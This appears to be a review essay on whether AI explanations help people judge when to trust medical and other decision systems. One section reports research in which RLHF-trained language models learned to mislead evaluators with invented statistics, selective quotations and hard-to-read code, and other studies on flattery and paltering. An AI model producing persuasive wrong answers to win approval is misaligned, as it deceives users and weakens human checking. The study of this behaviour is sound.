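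Explanations can also make people think they understand more than they do. Rozenblit and Keil found that people felt they knew how everyday objects such as bicycles and zips worked until they had to explain them in detail. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites alongside this a study by Chromik and colleagues, whose participants read explanations of an AI model and felt that they understood its behaviour, but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases. Prediction is a good test of understanding because a doctor who understood when a program goes wrong could say in advance which patients it would misjudge.

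*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) warns that users generalise from what an explanation states to what it leaves unspecified. For example, if a program reports that a low platelet count raised its estimate for dengue, a doctor may conclude that a normal count would have lowered the estimate, or that the program treats platelets the same way in children, although the explanation covers neither point. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) describes another mistake, in which people who feel that they understand a system assume they could step in and correct it.

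Some explanations reassure people even though they contain no information. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) studied how people respond to requests, such as one to go ahead of others at a photocopier. They compared real reasons with "placebic" ones, which have the form of a reason but add nothing, such as "because I have to make copies". According to *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people accepted less informative excuses when the inconvenience was small, and Langer and colleagues proposed that people examine a reason closely only if something prompts them to. People are more likely to notice that a reason is missing than that it is empty. In a partial replication and extension, Folkes (1985) questioned how mindless such compliance is.

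Eiband and colleagues (2019) tried the same comparison with software. They gave 30 people a prototype that recommended meals with no explanation, an empty explanation or a real one. The empty explanations produced levels of trust similar to the real ones. The sample was small, and the study measured trust rather than reliance. The stakes were also low. On Langer and colleagues' account, higher stakes should make people read more carefully, which gives some reason to doubt that empty explanations would work as well on a surgeon. In hospitals, the problem is more likely to arise in routine work, where nobody looks closely at the fortieth alert of a shift.

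People interpret explanations according to what they already believe. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* argues that a user whose intuition matches the AI's recommendation may study the supporting reasons and dismiss the caveats. A doctor who already suspects dengue will probably find "recently in Thailand" persuasive and pass over a note that the program has little data on returning travellers. The explanation then makes her more confident in a diagnosis she already saw little reason to recheck. If she suspects influenza, she may instead focus on the caveat and dismiss the reasons, so this tendency can cause under-reliance as well as over-reliance.

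These mechanisms may not always raise acceptance. *To explain or not to explain?*, a review of explainability in clinical decision support, cites experimental evidence that explanations may not make people follow a system more, but may still make its wrong predictions harder to recognise. The critics' claim about judgement matters most for justified trust, and it could hold even where explanations persuade nobody.

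### Explaining a model and justifying one decision

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) brought the objection to medicine in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. They argue that current methods can help describe how a model behaves in general but cannot reliably justify a decision about a particular patient. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* uses the terms "global" for explanations of a model as a whole and "local" for explanations of a single result.

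Explanations that are sometimes wrong are more useful to developers than to doctors, because developers can compare many of them and test the patterns they find. Suppose developers examine explanations for 10,000 chest X-rays and find that many point to a label in the corner of the image. Even if some of those explanations are wrong, the pattern is worth investigating, and the developers can cover the label and see whether the predictions change. A doctor with one patient has only one explanation. Rudin's objection to imitation models applies here too, since the doctor cannot tell whether that explanation is one of the wrong ones.

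Heat maps illustrate the problem. They colour the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. If a program reports pneumonia and the map colours the lower left lung red, a doctor can see which area influenced the prediction but not what the program detected there. The program could have responded to the cloudy patch that a radiologist would look for, the edge of the heart, or a texture that the scanner produced. A doctor who expects pneumonia will naturally assume it was the cloudy patch.

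The maps may also point to the wrong place. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* reports a study in which heat maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating several kinds of abnormality. The comparison doesn't settle whether the maps misreported what the program used or correctly showed it using the wrong part of the image. In the second case, a map would be valuable to a developer. Either way, a doctor who takes the red area as the location of the disease will sometimes be wrong.

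Babic and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about explanations that developers add to black-box models after the fact. Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* quotes their term for the result, "ersatz understanding," in which the doctor wrongly believes they understand the model better. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend validating the model thoroughly instead, and they caution against requiring explainability for clinical use.

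### When training rewards seeming right

Heat maps are by-products of a calculation and aren't trained to please people, but developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare the model's outputs, a second model called a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and the developers then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. An answer's correctness, a person's judgment of its correctness, and the reward model's score can all differ, and training directly optimizes only the score.

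A hypothetical example shows how training a model on raters' approval could favour persuasion. Suppose the model answers half its questions correctly, and raters approve 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 65%. Raising its accuracy to 60% would increase approval to 70%. Making its wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve 60% of them, would increase approval to 75% with no gain in accuracy. If convincing wording is also easier to learn than better reading or mathematics, training will tend to improve the wording first.

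In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens without anyone intending it. They gave small language models two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem.

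The researchers used two reward models for the reading task. A task-specific model imitated people's judgments of answers and arguments, and a general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare the outputs of different models. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset, because people in a pilot had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

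They then hired 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering. The readers had the passage in front of them and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The programmers had ten minutes and could write tests and run the code. Correct judgments earned more money, and nobody knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

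| Task and reward | Evaluators' approval of wrong outputs, before and after RLHF | Evaluators' overall error rate, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The approval figures for wrong outputs cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the two versions are compared on the same questions. Approval of all outputs rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points in the three settings, while correctness hardly improved. In the task-specific reading setting, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

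These results go beyond the claim that explanations raise acceptance of all answers, right or wrong. With the general reward, the model was right about half the time both before and after training, so the error rates imply that the gap between evaluators' acceptance of right and wrong answers shrank from roughly 0.18 to 0.04. Since approval rose 9.4 points overall, nearly all the extra approval went to wrong answers.

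The change came from the outputs, not from careless evaluators. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Before RLHF, a model defending a wrong answer might begin by arguing for A and finish by arguing for B. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and its invented statistics and selected quotations were more convincing. Its wrong programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so people relied on tests instead of reading the code. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The earlier model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3% of those tests but failed the first one its evaluator wrote.

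Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness itself. Accuracy improved and the remaining mistakes misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem. Rewarding correctness is only a partial remedy, because it removes an incentive to persuade but does not reward readability, as Kirchner and colleagues found.

### What later work changed

Others soon treated the finding as a fact about ordinary training. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), for example, called it a real-world demonstration of the paper's own theory. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the reading experiment had given the model little chance to learn the truth.

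During training, the software cut each passage to about 482 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86–88% no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. When the researchers reran the original set-up, the trained model answered about 98% of questions with the same letter and invented support for it.

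They then repeated the training with the general reward and a newer model, let the model reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original training it had stayed near 50%. When they put the missing-passage faults back but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. So the original result depended partly on the older model or the way it answered, as well as on the missing text.

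The critique is also limited, because Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human participants, so nobody knows whether people would have judged the improved model's mistakes more accurately. The programming experiment had milder faults. The software cut roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. The critics wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

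In a reply that Chandna and colleagues published with a version of the critique, Wen and colleagues said that truncation is common in popular training software. They also said that they had withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate human raters, who have no time to check long references. That defence narrows the claim to training in which the judge cannot check the answers, and their reading experiment is poor evidence about other training. The people in the study did accept more wrong answers, but the size of the increase is a poor guide to current commercial models.

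Even the critics say that optimising for feedback has led production systems to mislead people, although that feedback came from users rather than paid raters. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. It also summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Training on such preferences rewards a model for giving readers the explanations they already favour, which would strengthen the confirmation effect described above.

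*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF on several kinds of misleading language. After RLHF, the share of responses with a perfect rating passed 80%, a 48% increase, while in a marketplace test the model produced more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression). These results alone do not show that readers believed more falsehoods. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues, without measuring the effect, that this pattern arises because raters penalise admissions of uncertainty and so teach models to sound sure.

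Researchers have also become more cautious about this kind of evidence. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many studies of deception and sycophancy in AI models use unclear concepts or fragile experimental designs and read too much into models' behaviour. Fluri worked on both this paper and the critique of Wen and colleagues, so the two are not fully independent.

### Persuasion by good reasons

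Defenders of explanation reply that persuading people is part of its purpose. If a doctor suspects influenza, reads that the patient has a rash and a low platelet count, confirms both and changes her diagnosis, the explanation has rightly persuaded her. Persuasion is a fault only if an explanation for a wrong answer would have changed her mind just as easily. Experimental evidence that people accept more answers after explanations therefore doesn't support the critics unless those people also became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

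This reply is weaker when the explainer wants something other than the reader's understanding. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Symptom Checker* (2022) describes such a conflict in apps that advise people whether to seek care. The patient wants to know what is causing the symptoms, while the explanation is meant to build enough trust that the patient follows the advice, which reduces the load on the health system. An explanation designed for that purpose could fully achieve it and still leave the patient unable to spot bad advice.

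Defenders also deny that an explanation must reproduce everything inside a model. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* includes an argument that compares AI explanations with the ideal gas law, which simplifies how gases behave but still helps people understand them. The comparison is fair, but it means AI explanations should be judged by the same standard as the gas law. Physicists trust the law because it predicts what a gas will do in new conditions, and they know roughly when it fails. Chromik and colleagues' participants could not make such predictions about the AI model. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, also defend explainable AI after revisiting the criticisms, so the medical debate remains open.

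The stronger reply is that persuasion does harm only when readers cannot check the answers. If raters of the invented model that is right half the time now reject 95% of its wrong answers, however well worded, then better wording does not raise approval. Raising accuracy from 50% to 60%, however, lifts approval from 47.5% to 56%. Checking would therefore protect readers and change what training rewards. Chandna and colleagues' rerun fits this account, since giving the passage back to the model and its judge greatly improved accuracy. Sources may help human readers in the same way. *Understanding, Challenging, and Demystifying Perceptions of Gig Worker Vulnerabilities* cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which sources helped people tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

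But people who have the means to check an output can still approve wrong ones. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study could run the code, had ten minutes and earned more for being right, yet they approved almost half of the wrong programs the model wrote after RLHF. Their tests were short and simple, much like the tests used to reward the model in training. When a model has effectively been trained against a check, that check will miss many of its mistakes. The prover-verifier game counters this by updating the verifier every round, whereas a doctor or lawyer usually keeps checking the same way while the software changes.

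## The view that trust should rest on tested reliability

Some philosophers and statisticians think people are justified in trusting a system that has done well in good tests, whether or not they can follow its reasoning. A doctor who cannot count on catching a program's mistakes can still ask how often it makes them, which they consider the better question. Jacovi and colleagues called trust based on tested performance "extrinsic", and its defenders point out that medicine has long depended on it.

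### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they understand the forces and materials involved. Doctors seldom have such complete knowledge, so requiring them to explain how a treatment works would exclude some effective treatments.

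Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer, reasoning that removing more tissue would leave less cancer to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because these people were developing cancer and dying more often than the comparison group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although there is usually a theory of why each should work.

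The argument also applies to doctors. When a doctor judges how a patient's age and other illnesses will affect a treatment, she draws on associations learned from experience and often cannot say which ones. The reasons she gives afterwards may not be the ones that led to her judgement. If a hospital accepts her judgement because of her results, it seems inconsistent to reject a program with better results because nobody can read it. Choosing a readable program that misses more cancers would harm some patients.

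However, the decisions people make with a program can differ in accuracy from the program itself. Suppose doctors are right 70% of the time alone, and are equally likely to follow a program whether it is right or wrong. If an opaque program is 90% accurate and they follow it in half of cases, they will be right 80% of the time. If a readable program is 85% accurate and they follow it in 90% of cases, they will be right 83.5% of the time. The less accurate program could therefore be better for patients, though only a trial with doctors could show whether it is.

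A test must also match the decision. Caruana and colleagues reported that a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care and the extra treatment protected them. But a hospital that used the scores to decide whom to send home would have endangered asthmatics. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model whose handling of asthma they could see and correct. Defenders of testing reply that the network correctly predicted death under usual care, and that hospitals should use it only for that purpose. Yet a test against past records would have counted the asthma pattern as a success. Without reading the model, researchers could have found the danger only through a trial in which the scores guided admissions.

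### Computational reliabilism

Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply it to medical AI under the name computational reliabilism. In their example, a program calculates chemotherapy doses, and medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if the program is reliable, even if nobody can trace the calculation.

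A good record alone does not make a program reliable, since it could be luck. If 1,000 programs guessed at random on ten two-way choices, about one would get all ten right. Durán and Jongsma therefore define a reliable system as one whose future results are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable system that has been lucky so far. To tell the two apart, they use four indicators that Durán and Formanek proposed for computer simulations. The last column of the table below gives invented examples.

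| Indicator | What it involves | Example for the dosing program |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Comparing results with known solutions and with experimental data | Developers compare its doses with doses that worked in trials |
| Robustness analysis | Finding out whether a result depends on an arbitrary feature of the model | They change an assumption that should not matter and see whether the doses move |
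| History of implementations | Examining past successes and failures in building and running such systems | They look at how similar dosing programs have performed |
| Expert knowledge | Asking specialists to judge the system and its results | Cancer specialists review a sample of doses |

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation tools cannot justify trust in an opaque program. Suppose a second program produces a heat map or decision tree to show how the first one reached its answer. The doctor then needs a reason to believe that the second program describes the first correctly. If the second program is also opaque, the doctor has the same problem with it. This supports Rudin's complaint about models that imitate black boxes, but it doesn't apply to her alternative, a model people can read directly, such as three rules about age and prior offences. Durán and Jongsma reply to Rudin that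 insisting on readable models might defeat the purpose of using AI, which she would dispute.

Their position on transparency is not entirely consistent. They say that computational reliabilism does not require it, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable. They also accept that medical AI needs some changes and additions to the four indicators. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma write that one worry their critics shared was about the merits of reliabilism as an alternative to transparency.

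Even a justified belief in an algorithm's result may not settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups can accept the prediction and claim to put safety first. Durán and Jongsma therefore hold that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for acting on a result. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. They mention several common fears, including that black boxes prevent accountability and make bias harder to detect.

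### Trustworthiness and intelligent accountability

The philosopher Onora O'Neill reached a related position by studying hospitals, schools and auditors. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, part of the BBC's Reith Lectures, O'Neill (2002) observed that British institutions were publishing more information about themselves than ever, while the public said it trusted them less. She argued that deception damages trust far more than secrecy does. Publishing more reduces secrecy but does not necessarily reduce deception, and people who know their words will become public may be less candid.

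Performance targets had side effects too. They gave schools a reason to pick easier exams and hospitals a reason to favor the procedures that shortened waiting lists fastest, regardless of what patients most needed. An AI developer whose customers compare a single accuracy score has a similar incentive to raise that score by the easiest means. O'Neill's alternative, "intelligent accountability", would have institutions account for their work to independent people with enough time and experience to judge it.

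In the 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill adds that people benefit from trusting only when they place their trust well. Investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions, while some parents distrusted the measles vaccine and put children at risk. Accountability should therefore encourage good performance and give outsiders evidence they can use. A system can do the first without the second. Medical consent forms, for example, are often so complex that patients sign without understanding them. Similarly, a doctor might not understand a long technical report on a diagnostic program, even if the report is complete.

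O'Neill argues that well-placed trust comes from active inquiry, and that people need information they can trace to a source and check, rather than a published success rate they must take on faith. Her view is close to that of the defenders of checkable answers, though she is concerned with claims about institutions. The statistician David Spiegelhalter applies her ideas to AI. In *Making Algorithms Trustworthy* (2018), he presented a conference of machine-learning researchers with her point that organisations should not aim to increase trust. In *Should We Trust Algorithms?* (2020), he proposes a four-part evaluation modelled on drug development and distinguishes claims made by an algorithm from claims made about it. For example, a doctor can use a blood test to check a program's claim that a patient has dengue, but no single patient can confirm or refute a claim about the program, such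 as that it is right 90% of the time.

### Where a track record runs out

A program's record of reliability in one place may not hold in another. Durán and Jongsma note that IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. This can happen even if the software works identically in both hospitals. Suppose a program correctly flags 90% of people with dengue and correctly clears 90% of people without it. In a Bangkok ward where half the fever patients have dengue, 90% of the people it flags will have the disease. In an Oslo clinic where 5% have it, only about 32% of those flagged will, because so many more patients don't have dengue that the false flags outnumber the correct ones. The program is 90% accurate in both places, but an Oslo doctor who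 took that figure as the chance that a flagged patient had dengue would greatly overestimate it.

An average can also hide a group for which the system fails. In a test of 1,000 patients, the program might be right about 855 of the 900 who stayed at home but only 45 of the 100 who recently travelled. It would then be right 90% of the time overall, but only 45% of the time for travellers. Testers would find the problem only if they thought to check travellers separately. Defenders of tested reliability can answer that regulators should approve a program for specific uses, as they approve a drug for specific conditions, and require tests on varied populations and continued audits. These measures would help, but tests can only cover groups that someone has thought of and recruited in sufficient numbers. A program that misses 14% of patients with a rare disease still has about a 5% chance of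 missing none in a test of 20. A software update may also make the program's past record a poor guide to its performance.

People harmed by a mistake have a moral claim to contest it, even when the program behind the decision is accurate on average. Suppose a judge keeps a defendant in jail because of a risk score, and a clerk has mistyped the number of prior offences. The defendant could find the error from a list of the facts that counted against him, but not from the program's success rate. Some laws give people a right to such reasons, but the moral claim does not depend on those laws.

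Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners whose workings they cannot fully explain. They argue that a patient needs a conversation about the risks of each treatment and how it fits her values, which a doctor can provide without explaining how the algorithm ranked the options. This is a good answer when the patient can refuse the recommendation, but it is much weaker in a bail hearing, where the defendant cannot refuse the decision.

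### What calibrated confidence means

Doctors can rely on tested reliability only if someone reports it to them in a form they can use. One such form is an overall accuracy figure. Many systems can also attach a confidence score to each answer. These scores are calibrated if they match how often the system is right, so that about 80% of the answers marked 80% are correct. A single answer cannot show whether the scores are calibrated, because a correct diagnosis is consistent with almost any percentage.

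Calibration alone does not make confidence scores useful. In an invented example, three programs are each correct for 160 of 200 patients. The doctor using them is right 75% of the time without their help, on both easy and hard cases, and follows a program whenever it shows a score above 75%.

| Program | Confidence displayed | Share actually right | Doctor's correct decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
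| A | 80% for everyone | 80% | 160 |
| B | 95% for 100 patients, 65% for the other 100 | 95% and 65% | 170 |
| C | 99% for 100 patients, 90% for the other 100 | 95% and 65% | 160 |

Program A is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the doctor tell which answers are more likely to be right. Program B is calibrated and also separates its stronger answers from its weaker ones, so the doctor knows when to use her own judgement. Program C separates them just as well, but its scores are too high, so she follows it on all 200. She could do as well with C as with B if she learned that the answers C scores at 90% are right 65% of the time.

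### What people do with accuracy figures and confidence scores

A single accuracy figure has the same weakness as Program A's scores. People can use it to decide how much to rely on a system in general, but not which answers to reject. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, point to this problem in Lai and Tan's experiment on detecting deception, where the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%. When people were told the AI's accuracy, they accepted more of its advice, whether it was right or wrong. Their decisions improved because the AI was much better than they were, as in the earlier example of Dr Brown.

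Zhang and colleagues tested whether confidence scores would do better when people and the AI were more evenly matched. They asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year, using details such as age, education and occupation. In each of 40 cases, participants gave their own answer, then chose between it and the AI's. They gained five cents for a correct final answer and lost two for a wrong one. Some saw a confidence score, worded as how many times out of ten the model was correct on similar individuals. The score was the model's own estimated probability, which the researchers had found to match its actual results closely.

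Without confidence scores, participants chose the AI's answer about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. With scores, they chose it much more often when its confidence was above 80%, and somewhat less often when it was below 60%. The effect appeared even among participants who had to decide whether to hand over a case before seeing the AI's answer. But the scores did not detectably improve final accuracy.

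The reason is that the AI was more accurate than the participants at every level of its confidence. Overall, it was right 75% of the time, while participants working alone were right 65% of the time. In a two-way choice, exactly one side is right whenever they disagree, so the side that is more accurate on a set of cases is also right in most of the disagreements. When a low confidence score led participants to keep their own answers, those answers were therefore less accurate on average than the AI's. When the score was high, participants seldom disagreed with the AI. Calibrated scores can improve decisions only if people know something that helps where the AI is weak. Specialists may well have such knowledge, but these participants were not specialists. The experiment also had only nine people in each version, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

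Language models add a further difficulty because they usually express uncertainty in words, if at all. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured a calibration gap, between a model's confidence in its answers and people's confidence in them, and a discrimination gap, between how well the model and its users can tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones. According to UC Irvine (2025), where Steyvers works, people generally overestimated the accuracy of the models' answers, but explanations adapted to convey uncertainty could help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The wording of such an explanation works as a confidence score, so it can only be as informative as the model's internal estimate of when it is likely to be wrong.

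### Performance on similar cases

An AI system's confidence score can be badly wrong on the cases it handles worst. A program trained on few returning travellers might display "influenza, 95%" for a patient with dengue. The doctor would get no warning from the score, but might get one from the program's past results on travellers. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Wang and three others, 2026) draws on a controlled study of 272 participants that compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance. Participants' decisions improved when they were told how the AI had performed on similar earlier cases, but not when they were told its overall accuracy. The information about similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was confident but wrong.

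Participants made better decisions without reporting that they understood the system any better, which is the reverse of the illusion of explanatory depth. Wang and colleagues suggest that calibration develops through exposure rather than explanation. That goes somewhat beyond the result, since participants may just have read the past results and acted on them. Some researchers would also count the past results as an explanation. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) includes a system's performance among twelve forms of explanation for people without technical training. But a list of past results doesn't give a doctor a reason for a particular diagnosis or let her check any part of it. If the list improves her decisions, it does so by showing her when to be suspicious.

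The finding is promising, but it comes from one study, and hospitals would face a statistical problem in applying it. The more closely past cases must resemble the current patient, the fewer will qualify. If a program was right about 900 of 1,000 patients, its true success rate is probably between 88% and 92%. If it was right about 9 of the 10 most similar patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to over 99%. Someone also has to decide what counts as similar, and a program that matched patients only by age and temperature would miss the trip to Thailand.

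## Whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones

A doctor can learn from a program's record on similar cases when to be suspicious of its answer, even if she sees no reasons for it. Defenders of legible outputs expect reasons to widen the gap between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, while critics expect reasons to make people accept more answers, whether right or wrong. An experiment can test these predictions only if it reports results for right and wrong advice separately, and many don't. The experiments below took place outside medicine, mostly with online workers and students.

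### Experiments before language models

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge whether reviews were positive and to answer questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. They chose an AI about as accurate as the participants, so participants could not gain simply by deferring to it, as Dr Brown did. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

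*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021) tested readable models of the kind Rudin recommends. About 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. All of them saw the model's estimates, but only some could see how much each feature added to the price. People who could see this for a model with few features were better at predicting its estimates. However, they did not follow the model more closely when that would have helped them, and seeing how the model calculated prices made people worse at correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted them. This is some evidence against Rudin's recommendation, though her case rests largely on developers and courts examining a model at length, and these participants made quick estimates.

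Some explanations did help. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes work by Chen and colleagues in which non-experts classified census records and short texts with an AI's advice. Showing them similar examples improved their overall performance, but highlighting the features that had influenced the AI did not. Examples add evidence about how comparable cases turned out, much as a program's past results do, while highlights only point to something already on the screen.

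*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, as *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) recounts. In one such task, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. The AI's explanations made no significant difference to how well the combinations performed. This result covers overall performance, so it does not show whether people accepted fewer wrong answers. It also averages over many kinds of explanation, so some could have helped while others did harm.

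### Explanations in place of the source

Earlier experiments tested explanations made of highlighted words or lists of numbers, but language models explain their answers in fluent text. Kim and colleagues (2025) tested such explanations on general-knowledge questions in a large preregistered experiment (they recorded their plans before collecting data). According to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations alone increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the response cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

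*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared showing people an AI's explanation with showing them the source text. The researchers gave 162 online participants facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of these were plausible errors that the researchers had planted. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a search algorithm ranked as most relevant, and a third saw only a language model's explanation of the answer.

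The explanation group was the fastest, taking 25 seconds per answer against 46 for the article group, and felt just as confident. It accepted 86.5% of the answers, while the article group accepted 71.5%. Overall accuracy was 80.8% with explanations and 85.7% with the article, a difference that was not statistically significant. If 30% of the answers were wrong, these averages imply that people with explanations accepted about 60% of the wrong answers, and people with the article about 26%. Overall accuracy hid most of this harm because most answers were right, so accepting an answer was usually correct. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the same acceptance rates would produce accuracies of about 69% with explanations and 82% with the article.

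Short extracts from the article did much better than explanations. People who saw the extracts took 33 seconds and accepted about 19% of the wrong answers, though they also rejected more of the right ones. In an exploratory analysis, the groups were about equally accurate on simple facts such as a location. The differences appeared with lists and summaries, where a reader has to put together evidence from several places.

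The explanations were probably more persuasive because participants had been told that "a different AI" would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. The explanations actually came from the same model that had extracted the answers, and it was prompted to justify each one. It sometimes flagged a planted error, but participants usually read a defence of the answer and had reason to think it was an independent check. It is sensible to accept an answer that a second system has approved, so the experiment is good evidence against presenting a justification as a verification, but weaker evidence about explanations that readers know are one-sided.

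### Explanations alongside the source

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), all 208 participants could open the two documents behind each AI verdict, whether or not they also saw an explanation. They assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, the AI gave a verdict, which was wrong half the time, and a percentage for its certainty. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, a second read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only a restatement of the verdict and percentage. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or "do more research".

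Neither kind of explanation detectably changed how often people accepted right or wrong verdicts. However, people with explanations read less of the evidence. In the two groups that had them, 55% and 57% opened all of it, compared with 83% in the group without. People with explanations still judged about as well, perhaps because they turned to the documents when an explanation looked weak. Several reported spotting errors in the AI's logic this way.

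The percentages were less useful. Participants used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty, although the researchers had chosen the claims so that the AI was wrong equally often in both groups.

The evidence was easy to access in *Show me the evidence*, where the documents opened on the same screen, and only three of the 208 participants never opened one. Warren and colleagues note that participants in the earlier question-answering research opened a linked source only 22–28% of the time. Cited sources may have reduced over-reliance in that research partly because they looked credible, whereas nobody in *Show me the evidence* knew who had written the documents.

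### Explanations in place of nothing

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tried to ensure that participants could not check an AI's answers for themselves. The 125 participants, who had finished secondary school, judged answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from India's highly competitive JEE Advanced engineering exam. Most could follow some of the material but could not solve the problems. Each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

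One group of 25 saw only the answer. The other groups also saw the raw reasoning that DeepSeek R1 produced before answering, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer that another model wrote afterwards, or arguments for and against the answer.

The table sets these results beside the two previous experiments. The percentages for Irons and colleagues are derived from their averages.

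| Experiment | What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irons and colleagues | Full article | 91% | 26% | 65 |
| | Extracts from the article | 84% | 19% | 65 |
| | AI explanation | 98% | 60% | 38 |
| Warren and colleagues | Evidence only | 73% | 36% | 37 |
| | Evidence and explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 37 |
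| | Evidence and explanation of uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 39 |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 |
| | Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 |
| | Summary of reasoning | 66% | 51% | 15 |
| | Raw reasoning | 75% | 54% | 21 |
| | Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 |

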